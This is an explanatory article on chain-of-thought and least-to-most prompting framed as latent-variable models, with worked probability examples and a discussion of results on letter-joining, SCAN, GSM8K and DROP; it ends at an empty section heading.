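# Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting as latent-variable models

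## What are chain-of-thought prompting, least-to-most prompting and latent-variable models?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. In least-to-most prompting, a closely related technique, the model first splits the problem into subproblems and then solves them in order. Both techniques date from 2022 and made the models of that time more accurate on multi-step problems without further training. Latent-variable models are much older and come from statistics. They are probabilistic models that include an unobserved quantity, such as which kind of coin was tossed when only the results are seen. The two subjects are connected because a language model is a probabilistic model of text, and the steps it writes are text.

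### Language models as distributions over strings

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Modern models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. In the textbook's running example the string is "So long and thanks for", and the likely next words are "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If "all" comes next, it joins the string, and the model computes a new distribution in which "the" has 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a string of any length:

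p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar reads "given". A special token marks the end of a text, so the formula covers complete strings as well as fragments.

A prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. It fixes the first tokens, and the probability of each possible continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. This is enough to make a text predictor answer questions. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and signals that an answer should follow, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable token after that, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

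Probabilities alone produce no text. Something has to pick a token at each step, and the name for that choice is decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Between the two lies a setting called temperature, written τ. The network first computes a raw score uᵢ for each token i, and the probability of that token is

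pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for the four words above, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At τ = 1 the formula gives the probabilities already quoted. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is nearly greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Sampling produces whole strings with exactly the probabilities of the product formula only at τ = 1, which matters for any argument about what a set of sampled texts represents.

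Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable string. Suppose the best word after "all" had a probability of 0.5, while some word after "the" had 0.9. The greedy path through "all" would then have probability 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22, while the path through "the" would have 0.33 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30. Beam search partly fixes this by keeping several partial strings at once.

The terms "few-shot", "one-shot" and "zero-shot" prompt come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples of the task (typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments), followed by the new case. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. The network's weights don't change in any of these settings. The examples alter the distribution over answers in the same way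 as any other text that precedes the answer.

### One word problem, three prompts

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a very small problem as a worked example. Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa; how many do the two have between them? A one-shot prompt puts this question and its solution first and a new question after them. The three methods differ in what stands between the example question and its answer. In shortened and slightly altered wording:

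| | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Least-to-most prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the example question | The answer is 12. | Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. Together that makes 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. | Two smaller questions come first: (1) What is Anna's number of apples? (2) What is the total for both? (1) Anna has 5 + 2 = 7. (2) Together that makes 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. |
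| What the model writes for the new question | An answer | Steps, then an answer | A list of subproblems, a solution to each, then an answer |

The model continues the pattern in its prompt. After a direct prompt, the likely continuation of the new question is a number, while after a chain-of-thought prompt it is a passage of working that ends in a number. This passage is also known as a rationale, trace or thought. Here it is called a chain and written as T, with Q for the question and A for the answer. Least-to-most prompting adds an ordered list of subproblems, called the decomposition and written as D.

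The table shows least-to-most prompting in a compressed form, with one prompt demonstrating both the splitting and the solving. The full method has two stages with separate prompts. In the first, the prompt contains examples of problems broken into parts, followed by the apples problem, and the model returns the subproblem of how many apples Anna has. The original question becomes the last subproblem. In the second stage, the user (in practice a short program) sends the subproblems one at a time. The first request contains some solved examples and the question about Anna, and the model returns 7. The next request repeats all of that, adds the model's answer and the original question, and the model returns 12.

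In least-to-most prompting, the model lists the subproblems before doing any arithmetic, then solves each one with the earlier solutions in its context. A chain-of-thought prompt doesn't demonstrate this planning. The model works out each step as it writes, and nothing marks where one subproblem ends and the next begins. The difference seems minor on two-step problems like this one, but Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for problems that need more steps than the examples in the prompt.

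### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Before chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting appeared in 2022, researchers had been training models on natural-language rationales since at least 2017. The most direct forerunner of the two methods is the "scratchpad" that Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced in *Show Your Work* (2021). They trained models to write out the intermediate results of a procedure before the final result. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, the larger models with scratchpads could add, and they had some success with nine and ten digits. Models trained only on questions and sums failed at every size the researchers tried, up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the paper concerns training, but one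 experiment relied on a prompt. Given four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, a 137-billion-parameter model got 20.1% right, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly.

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general method and named it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight examples by hand, each with a question, a chain and an answer, and used the same eight for nearly all of their arithmetic benchmarks. Their best-known result is for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. Its accuracy rose from 17.9% with direct answers to 56.9% with chains, as tabulated by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. That was a record at the time, just above the 55% achieved by a specially trained GPT-3 with a second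 model to check its solutions. The network and the questions were the same in both conditions and only the prompt changed, and later theory has tried to explain the difference in accuracy.

Wei and colleagues made two further observations that bear on that theory. First, the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Second, they read a small sample of chains from another Google model, LaMDA. Of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound and two reached the right answer by luck. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step.

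Kojima and colleagues then showed that a model could write a chain without being given examples. They placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and had the model continue. A second prompt, consisting of the question, the chain just written and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", extracted the result. With an OpenAI model of the period, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples with chains still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%. The sentence did not generally improve accuracy on commonsense questions, and on CommonsenseQA, one of the two benchmarks tested, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The two calls separate producing the chain from producing the answer, as the probabilistic description also does.

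Least-to-most prompting appeared in May 2022, the same month as Kojima's paper. Zhou and colleagues took the name from educational psychology, where it means a graded sequence of prompts that helps a student learn a skill.

Current models mostly do not need such prompts. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before it answers. In this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and successful attempts are made more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the resulting jump in performance to the end of 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, soon after OpenAI's o1. According to *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, a variant named R1-Zero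 showed that large-scale reinforcement learning can produce chain-of-thought behavior without starting from human-written chains. By August 2026, Jurafsky and Martin were listing this training as the fourth standard stage in building a language model.

Users' control over reasoning varies by model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" before the visible reply, depending on the problem. Users can adjust the reasoning effort but cannot turn it off in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, and the interface does not return the raw reasoning text. In Mistral's recent models, thinking is off by default and the user has to switch it on, according to the documentation of Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Users can therefore still run the 2022 comparison between a direct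 answer and a reasoned one on these Mistral models, but not on the two GPT-6.2 models.

### Latent variables

A latent variable influences what we observe but is not observed itself. For example, suppose 80% of the coins in a bag are fair and the other 20% are biased to land heads nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin and tosses it without revealing which kind it is. The result of the toss is an observed variable, and the kind of coin is a latent variable.

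Four terms describe what the onlooker can work out. The prior is the probability of each kind of coin before the toss, 0.8 and 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result for a given kind of coin: for heads, 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.9 if it is biased. The marginal is the overall probability of the result, and one obtains it by summing over the kinds of coin, each weighted by its prior:

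p(heads) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

The posterior is the probability of each kind of coin once the result is known. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for each kind is its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. After one head, the probability that the coin is biased is 0.18 / 0.58, or about 0.31. After three heads in a row with the same coin, it is about 0.59.

The marginal differs from the probability given by the most likely coin alone. Before any toss, the most likely coin is a fair one, which gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the marginal is 0.58. The gap is wider after three heads. The most likely coin is then a biased one, which gives 0.9 for the next toss, while the weighted sum gives about 0.74. One can also estimate the marginal without a formula by drawing a coin, tossing it once, putting it back, and repeating this many times. The share of heads approaches 0.58.

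Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied this scheme to prompting in *Language Model Cascades*. They treat the chain as the coin and the answer as the toss, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that could precede it, p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q) p(A | Q, T). The chain is called latent, even though the user can often read it, because the question and answer alone don't determine which chain came between them. The chain on the screen is one draw, and the sum also includes the other chains the model might have written.

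The comparison with coins is imperfect in two ways. First, the bag holds only two kinds of coin, but there are far too many possible chains to sum over, so every practical method has to approximate the sum. Second, and more seriously, a coin's bias determines its chance of landing heads, but nothing in the formula guarantees that the answer comes from the steps. The network still has the question as input when it reads the chain, so the answer might come directly from the question, or from the extra computation that writing the steps allows. What do we gain by treating the steps as a random variable, and where does doing so mislead us?

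## How is a chain of thought written as a probabilistic model?

In most probabilistic programs a random variable holds a number, such as a count or a temperature. Dohan and colleagues let it hold a string of text instead, and a language model supplies the probabilities. For a question Q, the joint probability of a chain T and an answer A is

p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) × p(A | Q, T)

Both factors on the right are products of token probabilities. For p(T | Q), the prompt contains the question, and for p(A | Q, T), it contains the question and the chain. The boundary between the chain and the answer is a convention. In the 2022 prompts, the phrase "The answer is" marks it. Reasoning models put special markers around their thinking, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same factorization to these models.

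Summing over all chains gives the answer marginal:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q) × p(A | Q, T)

### An example with three chains

A box holds 3 red pens and four times as many blue ones. How many pens does it hold? Suppose that a model can write only three chains in reply:

| Chain | p(T given Q) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12. | 0.40 | 12 |
| 4 × 3 = 12 blue pens, and 12 + 3 = 15. | 0.35 | 15 |
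| One group of red and four of blue make five groups of 3, and 5 × 3 = 15. | 0.25 | 15 |

The most likely chain leaves out the red pens and is the only one that ends in 12, so p(12 | Q) = 0.40. But 15 has the higher marginal probability, because two correct chains end in 15 and their probabilities add up to p(15 | Q) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

In this example each chain determines its answer, so p(A | Q, T) is always 1 or 0. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, work mainly with this special case, on the grounds that a good chain should leave no doubt about the answer. The general formula also allows values between 0 and 1. If the model answered 15 one time in ten after writing the first chain, that chain would add 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the marginal probability of 15, raising it from 0.60 to 0.64.

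Bayes' rule also gives the posterior over chains. Once we know that the answer is 15, the first chain in the table has probability 0, the second 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 0.58 and the third about 0.42.

### Why the sum is out of reach

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and many chains are longer than that. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of the same problem. Computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires summing over every text that could come before that word.

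The sum is hard to compute because it has many terms and because a language model's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire preceding text. If the next word depended only on the previous two, a program could group together all the texts that end in the same two words and compute the sum quickly, even with that many terms.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no fast general method exists for computing such sums, given standard conjectures in complexity theory. The proof uses an artificial model whose first m tokens are fair coin flips, each of which sets one variable in a logical formula to true or false. The text ends there if the flips make the formula true, and otherwise the model adds one more token. The probability that a text ends right after the flips is therefore the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ᵐ. For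 "x or y", three of the four combinations work, so the probability is 3/4. A fast method for such sums could quickly count the solutions of any logical formula, which is #P-hard. The same construction shows that finding the single most likely text is NP-hard, because a text that satisfies the formula has twice the probability of one that doesn't. Both results concern the worst case, and the sum may well be easier for a particular model and question.

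Drawing one text from the artificial model, however, takes only m coin flips and one check of the formula. Language models are also easy to sample from. Ancestral sampling, which is ordinary generation at temperature 1, draws chains with the correct probabilities even though nobody can add those probabilities up.

According to Dohan and colleagues, the most common way to approximate the sum over chains in 2022 was to look for the most likely chain with beam search and use it in place of the whole sum. Greedy decoding is a cruder version of this. If the search succeeds, it returns 12 for the pens on every run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) criticizes deterministic decoding for discarding the other branches, however much probability they have. A single sampled chain gives 15 with probability 0.60. With many sampled chains, the share that end in 15 approaches 0.60, so self-consistency, which returns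 the most frequent answer, would probably return 15.

### Cascades as diagrams and programs

Statisticians often draw such models as graphs, with a circle for each variable. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first variable is an input to the distribution of the second, and shading marks a variable whose value is known. In the graph for chain-of-thought prompting, arrows run from Q to T, from T to A, and from Q directly to A. A rectangle called a plate marks a group of variables that repeats. Here the group is a shaded question, chain and answer, repeated for each worked example in the prompt, with arrows to the answer to the new question. If the chains in the plate are unshaded, the graph describes data that contain questions and answers but no reasoning, which is the situation the training method STaR addresses.

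The same model also fits in a short program:

```
Q = the user's question
T = sample a thought, given Q
A = sample an answer, given Q and T
return A
```

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) describes a probabilistic programming language as an ordinary language plus a way to draw random variables and an "observe" command that conditions the program on a variable's value. Each run of the four lines above produces one chain and one answer, while the program defines the joint distribution. Dohan and colleagues call such a program a language model cascade when its strings are drawn from a language model. Elsewhere, "cascade" means a system that tries a small model first and passes hard inputs to a larger one, as in *Language Model Cascades: Token-level uncertainty and beyond* (2024). Unlike a fixed graph, a program can loop, with the model choosing after each step whether to continue.

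The 2022 paper is a position paper with little evidence. In its one experiment, the language model LaMDA played Twenty Questions against itself, with 50 sampled conversations for each of 40 concepts. The model solved 29% of the tasks, but the paper doesn't compare this result with that of any other method. The case for cascades depends on how well the notation describes methods that others had already invented.

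### Selection-inference and verifiers

One of those methods is selection-inference, from Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*. It is for logic puzzles that come with a list of facts, some of them irrelevant. Suppose the question is what Emily is afraid of. A selection step reads the question and the facts and picks out "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". An inference step then reads those two facts and produces "Emily is afraid of mice". The new fact joins the list, and the cycle can repeat. With F for the facts, S for the selection and I for the inference, one cycle is

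p(S, I | Q, F) = p(S | Q, F) × p(I | S)

The second prompt, which runs the inference step, leaves out the question, so the last factor contains no Q and the graph has no arrow from Q to I. On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model performed nearly three times as well with this method as when it answered directly, and nearly twice as well as with chain-of-thought prompting. Some of this improvement may come from the selection step rather than the missing arrow. The model often made up facts when it could write freely in that step, so Creswell and colleagues had it score the given facts and take the most probable ones instead.

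A verifier is a second model, or a second prompt, that judges whether reasoning is valid. In a cascade it becomes a variable V that equals 1 for "correct" and 0 otherwise. The program "observes" V = 1, although nobody has actually seen this value: the user imposes it as a condition and asks which answers are probable under it. For a chain of N steps T₁, …, T_N, each with its own verdict, Dohan and colleagues give the formula

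p(A | Q, all Vₜ = 1) ∝ Σ_T [ Πₜ p(Tₜ | T₁, …, Tₜ₋₁, Q) × p(Vₜ = 1 | T₁, …, Tₜ, Q) ] × p(A | T₁, …, T_N, Q)

The sign ∝ means that dividing by a constant at the end makes the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. The terms inside the brackets multiply the probability of writing each step by the probability that the verifier approves it. The sum still runs over every chain, but chains count for less if they contain steps the verifier is less likely to approve.

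In the pens example, each chain counts as a single step, and the verifier approves the three chains with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The weights become 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04, 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The probability of 15 is then 0.515 / 0.555, or about 0.93, up from 0.60. If a bad verifier approved the first chain with probability 0.9 and the others with 0.5, the wrong answer, 12, would become the most probable, at about 0.55. The condition V = 1 means only that the verifier approved the chain, which may still be wrong.

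This sum is no easier to compute than the plain one, so the usual substitute is to sample several solutions, score each with the verifier, and keep the best.

### What is true by definition and what is an assumption

The equation p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) × p(A | Q, T) is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any variables, even if the text between the question and the answer is unrelated to both, so no experiment could refute it. The same joint distribution can also be written as p(A | Q) × p(T | Q, A), in which the answer comes first and the chain of thought is an explanation added afterwards. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) make the general point that a latent-variable model need not be a causal model, since its latent variables often serve only to make it more expressive. Language models generate the chain of thought before the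 answer, but this order alone doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

The model's equations hold even in the extreme case where the chain has no effect on the answer, so that p(A | Q, T) = p(A | Q) for every T. The sum over chains then reduces to p(A | Q), because the chain probabilities add up to 1. The factorization allows this case because the model includes an arrow from Q to A, which lets the answer depend on Q directly.

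Predictions about experiments need further assumptions. Arguments about chains of thought rely mostly on five, and any one can fail while others hold.

| Assumption | Statement |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The direct answer has the same distribution as the answer marginal: p_direct(A given Q) = Σ_T p(T given Q) × p(A given Q, T). |
| Mediation | Once the chain is known, the question makes no further difference to the answer: p(A given Q, T) = p(A given T). |
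| Literal meaning | Rewording a chain without changing what it says leaves the distribution of answers the same, and changing a step that the conclusion depends on changes the answer to match. |
| Independent step errors | Each step is right with the same probability r, whatever happened earlier, so all n steps are right with probability rⁿ. |
| Largest marginal | The correct answer has a higher answer marginal than any single wrong answer. |

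Coherence does not follow from the chain rule, because the two sides of the equation come from different prompts. The prompt on the left makes the model reply at once, while the one on the right has it write a chain first. Zhou, Liu and colleagues use separate symbols for the two distributions for this reason. If coherence held exactly, a sampled answer would be equally likely to be right with or without a chain before it. PaLM's large gain from chains on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with that.

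Models can nevertheless be close to coherent when they judge probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for equipment with one of three faults. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the event given each fault. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate differed from the value implied by the other estimates by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for a probability near one half, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. However, the hidden variable in these tests has only a few possible values. The models also reasoned before every reply, including the "direct" one, so the results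 don't show how far a model's immediate answers agree with its reasoned ones.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) contrast mediation with its opposite in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Under mediation, the answer is independent of the question given the chain, so the chain is sufficient. At the other extreme, the answer is independent of the chain given the question, so the chain is unused. A model can fall anywhere between the two. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) imposed mediation by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a chain and then answer with the question removed from its input, which deletes the arrow from Q to A. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, which was most of the gain achieved by a similarly trained version that could still read the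 question and reached 63.3%.

A chain can mediate the answer without meaning what it says, because it could carry the answer in a private code. Viteri and colleagues argue that their chains did not use one, since chains from the Llama model were also informative for unrelated models, including the much older GPT-2. A chain that does mean what it says can still contain wrong steps. Creswell and colleagues write that chains are often wrong even when the final answer is right, and refer to examples in the appendix to Wei's paper. But only two of the 50 correct answers in Wei's sample were reached by luck, so "often" seems too strong for that model and task.

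Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that if step errors are independent and a single error is fatal, a model with accuracy r per step completes a task of ln(0.5) / ln(r) steps half the time. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. They tested whether errors are independent with a task that needs no planning, in which the model keeps a running sum of numbers from a list. When they inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, models that answered without thinking made more errors later on, while recent thinking models were largely unaffected.

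*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides a second check, using puzzles. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78% of puzzles that need 10 moves and 34% of those that need 30. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, the second figure would be about 0.78³, or 47%. Guo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to an error rate that grows as the chain gets longer. They also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

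Voting among sampled chains assumes that the correct answer has the largest marginal probability. That answer doesn't need a majority, only more probability than each competitor, but the assumption can fail. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, voting made things worse on 56.6% of the questions for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. Reasoning can also make wrong answers agree with one another. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the same models' reasoning mode on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This makes it easier for a single wrong answer to become more probable than the correct one.

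### "Latent reasoning" in hidden states

The word "latent" has a second use in this field. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studies "latent reasoning models" such as Coconut and CODI, which write no intermediate steps. An ordinary model turns its internal state into a token and then takes that token as input. Coconut and CODI feed the internal state, a long list of numbers, back in directly. Their steps are called latent because they are not text and nobody can read them, but the latent variable in a cascade is readable text. The internal states in these two models are also computed from the question with no random draw, so there is no distribution over steps to sum over.

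*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) nonetheless proposes a link between the two uses. A continuous state might represent several lines of reasoning at once, in which case the network would compute something like the sum over chains internally. The evidence for this in Coconut is weak. On a task that involves following links in a graph, Aswal and colleagues found the supposed signature of parallel search in a control model that doesn't feed its states back in. Removing Coconut's hidden steps at test time barely changed its accuracy on the graph task, from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the hidden steps matter there, but the researchers found little sign that these steps held several candidate results at once.

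## How is least-to-most prompting written in the same terms?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a single stretch of text between the question and the answer. Least-to-most prompting instead has it write a plan and a series of sub-answers, in response to different prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a list, so that "worm, jackson, widow, car" becomes "mnwr".

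The first prompt shows how to split a list into growing sublists and ends with the new list, which the model splits in the same way. A program then sends the sublists back one at a time, starting with "worm, jackson". Each request opens with the same two solved examples. One works out "think, machine" letter by letter. The other takes "ke" as the known result for "think, machine" and adds the "g" of "learning". As in the apples problem, each request also repeats the earlier solutions, so the last request already contains "mnw" and the model only has to add "r".

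### The two stages as one formula

The decomposition D is a list of subproblems q₁, …, qₙ, and the last of them is the original question. Let aᵢ be the model's solution to qᵢ, including any working, so that aₙ counts as the answer A. The answer marginal is then

p(A | Q) = Σ_D p(D | Q) × Σ_{a₁, …, aₙ₋₁} Πᵢ p(aᵢ | qᵢ, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁), with aₙ = A

Dohan and colleagues don't discuss least-to-most prompting. The formula comes from applying their framework to Zhou's procedure.

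Suppose the model is asked again about the box with 3 red pens and four times as many blue ones. With probability 0.9 it writes a sensible plan (how many blue pens, then how many pens in all), and otherwise it only repeats the question. With the sensible plan, it finds 12 blue pens with probability 0.95 and then gets from 12 to 15 with probability 0.98, but it never reaches 15 from a wrong number of blue pens. If it only repeats the question, it answers 15 with probability 0.6, as before. The marginal probability of 15 is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.90. In practice the program runs each stage once, so the user gets just one plan and one set of sub-answers from the double sum.

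In least-to-most prompting, the plan comes first and cannot be revised if a sub-answer shows that it was poor, whereas a chain of thought can change direction after any step.

In chain-of-thought prompting, a chain and its answer form one continuous text, and the language model assigns their joint probability after a single prompt. In least-to-most prompting, the factors in the formula above come from different prompts. The factor p(D | Q) comes from a prompt full of decompositions, while the others come from prompts full of solutions. The product is a proper distribution because each factor is, but no single prompt would make the language model assign these probabilities to these texts.

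The arrows in the graph depend on what the program copies into each request. In the letter task, the request for "worm, jackson" doesn't contain the rest of the list, so the question influences the first sub-answer only through the plan. Zhou's two-stage prompts for math word problems put the full problem above every subproblem, which adds an arrow from Q to each sub-answer. Selection-inference leaves the question out of its inference step, so that step has no direct arrow from Q.

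### Longer lists and the constant-error assumption

For the letter task, Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on 500 lists of common English words at each of five lengths. The worked examples had only two or three words, so every test list was longer than those in the prompt. Direct answers were never right. Chain-of-thought answers were right on most of the four-word lists but on fewer than a third of the twelve-word lists. Least-to-most prompting lost much less accuracy as the lists got longer.

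These figures allow a test of the assumption that every step has the same, independent chance of error. The calculation is not in the paper. If each word carries a fixed risk, accuracy on twelve words should be the cube of accuracy on four, and the other lengths follow in the same way:

| Accuracy (%) by number of words | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, measured | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
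| Chain-of-thought, predicted from length 4 | – | 77.3 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 59.7 |
| Least-to-most, measured | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, predicted from length 4 | – | 91.1 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 83.1 |

Both methods fall short of the prediction at length 12, chain-of-thought by 28 points and least-to-most by 9. Counting words makes the least-to-most prediction slightly too high, because the first request covers two words, so a four-word list takes 3 requests and a twelve-word list takes 11. Counting requests instead lowers the prediction for twelve words to 79.7%. The prediction is also sensitive to chance because it is fitted at length 4 alone, and a change of one percentage point in accuracy at that length moves it by three or more. A constant error rate of 2.7% per request gives accuracies of 92.1%, 87.2%, 82.6%, 78.2% and 74.0% for the five lengths, all within two points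 of the measurements.

No constant per-word success rate fits the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting at both list lengths. A rate that matches the 31.8% accuracy at twelve words implies 68.3% at four, which is 16 points too low. Something in the chains gets harder as the lists get longer.

The outputs in the paper's appendix suggest that the difficulty lies in joining the letters. Zhou and colleagues print five failed chains, one for each list length, and in all five the model correctly names the last letter of every word but makes a mistake when it joins them. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it lists n, e, s and n, then writes "ness" instead of "nesn". The worked examples join only two or three letters, while the test requires joining up to twelve. Least-to-most prompting breaks up this step, since each request adds one letter to an existing string, much as in the examples.

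Joining is still the weak point. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failed twelve-word lists, and 19 contained a joining error, usually a dropped letter. Later requests don't correct the error because they start from the faulty result. On one list, the model joined "darln" and "e" into "darle", and the "n" stayed missing.

Even with more examples, chain-of-thought prompting was less accurate than least-to-most prompting. It reached 38.4% on twelve words with eight worked examples (573 tokens), while the least-to-most solution prompt scored 74.0% with two examples (123 tokens).

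### SCAN: chains without any gain

SCAN is a 2018 benchmark in which a system translates commands into actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Its length split reserves the longest action sequences for the test, and ordinary neural networks do badly on it even after training on thousands of examples. Zhou and colleagues used the same prompt, containing 14 translated and explained commands, for both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. Least-to-most prompting added only a decomposition prompt, with eight examples of how to split a command, and the separate requests that result from the split.

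Code-davinci-002 was right 16.7% of the time when it answered directly, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The model wrote intermediate text under both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, so accuracy depended on which latent variable it used, not just on having one. In the printed chain-of-thought examples, the model splits a command at "and" or "after" and then translates each half, such as "jump around left twice", in one step. The least-to-most plan builds up to that phrase through "jump left" and "jump around left", and each translation reuses the one before. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the plan and how much from solving the parts in separate requests.

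Writing the method as a product also helps locate errors, since each failure comes from either the plan or one of the solutions. All 13 failures of code-davinci-002 on SCAN were solution errors. The model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around" in six cases and treated "after" as "and" in seven. An older model, code-davinci-001, reached 60.7% accuracy, and 7 of its 20 sampled failures involved a faulty plan.

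### Word problems and reading passages

The advantage was much smaller on the math word problems of GSM8K. The main test there used a single example, about Elsa's and Anna's apples, with planning and solving in one text. The formula with separate prompts doesn't describe this setup, because the plan is the first part of a chain.

| Accuracy (%) by steps in the expected solution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | All |
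|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 76.7 | 67.3 | 59.4 | 39.1 | 60.9 |
| Least-to-most | 74.5 | 68.9 | 59.7 | 45.2 | 62.4 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from problems that need at least five steps, while the example has two. Zhou and colleagues also ran the full two-stage method with several examples from GSM8K's training problems. It scored 68.0%, and a chain-of-thought prompt built on the same problems scored 68.6%. They note that most test questions needed no more steps than these examples did. In the letter task, too, least-to-most prompting gained most on the longest lists, which went furthest beyond the prompt's examples.

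The gains were larger on the numerical questions of DROP, a benchmark of reading passages. On most passages, accuracy rose from 74.8% with chain-of-thought prompting to 82.5% with least-to-most prompting. On passages about football, where chain-of-thought prompting had done worse than direct answers (62.7%), it rose from 59.6% to 73.4%. Zhou and colleagues think this is because most DROP questions are trivial to split.

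The weaker factor is solving the subproblems on DROP and planning on GSM8K. Of 20 failures on DROP, 13 came from a wrong solution to a subproblem, 4 from a bad plan and 3 from errors in the benchmark's answers. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every failed problem once a person had written the decomposition, though they give no count. Planning prompts also transfer poorly between different kinds of problems. A prompt that shows how to split math problems doesn't teach the model to split a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

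### Later decomposition methods

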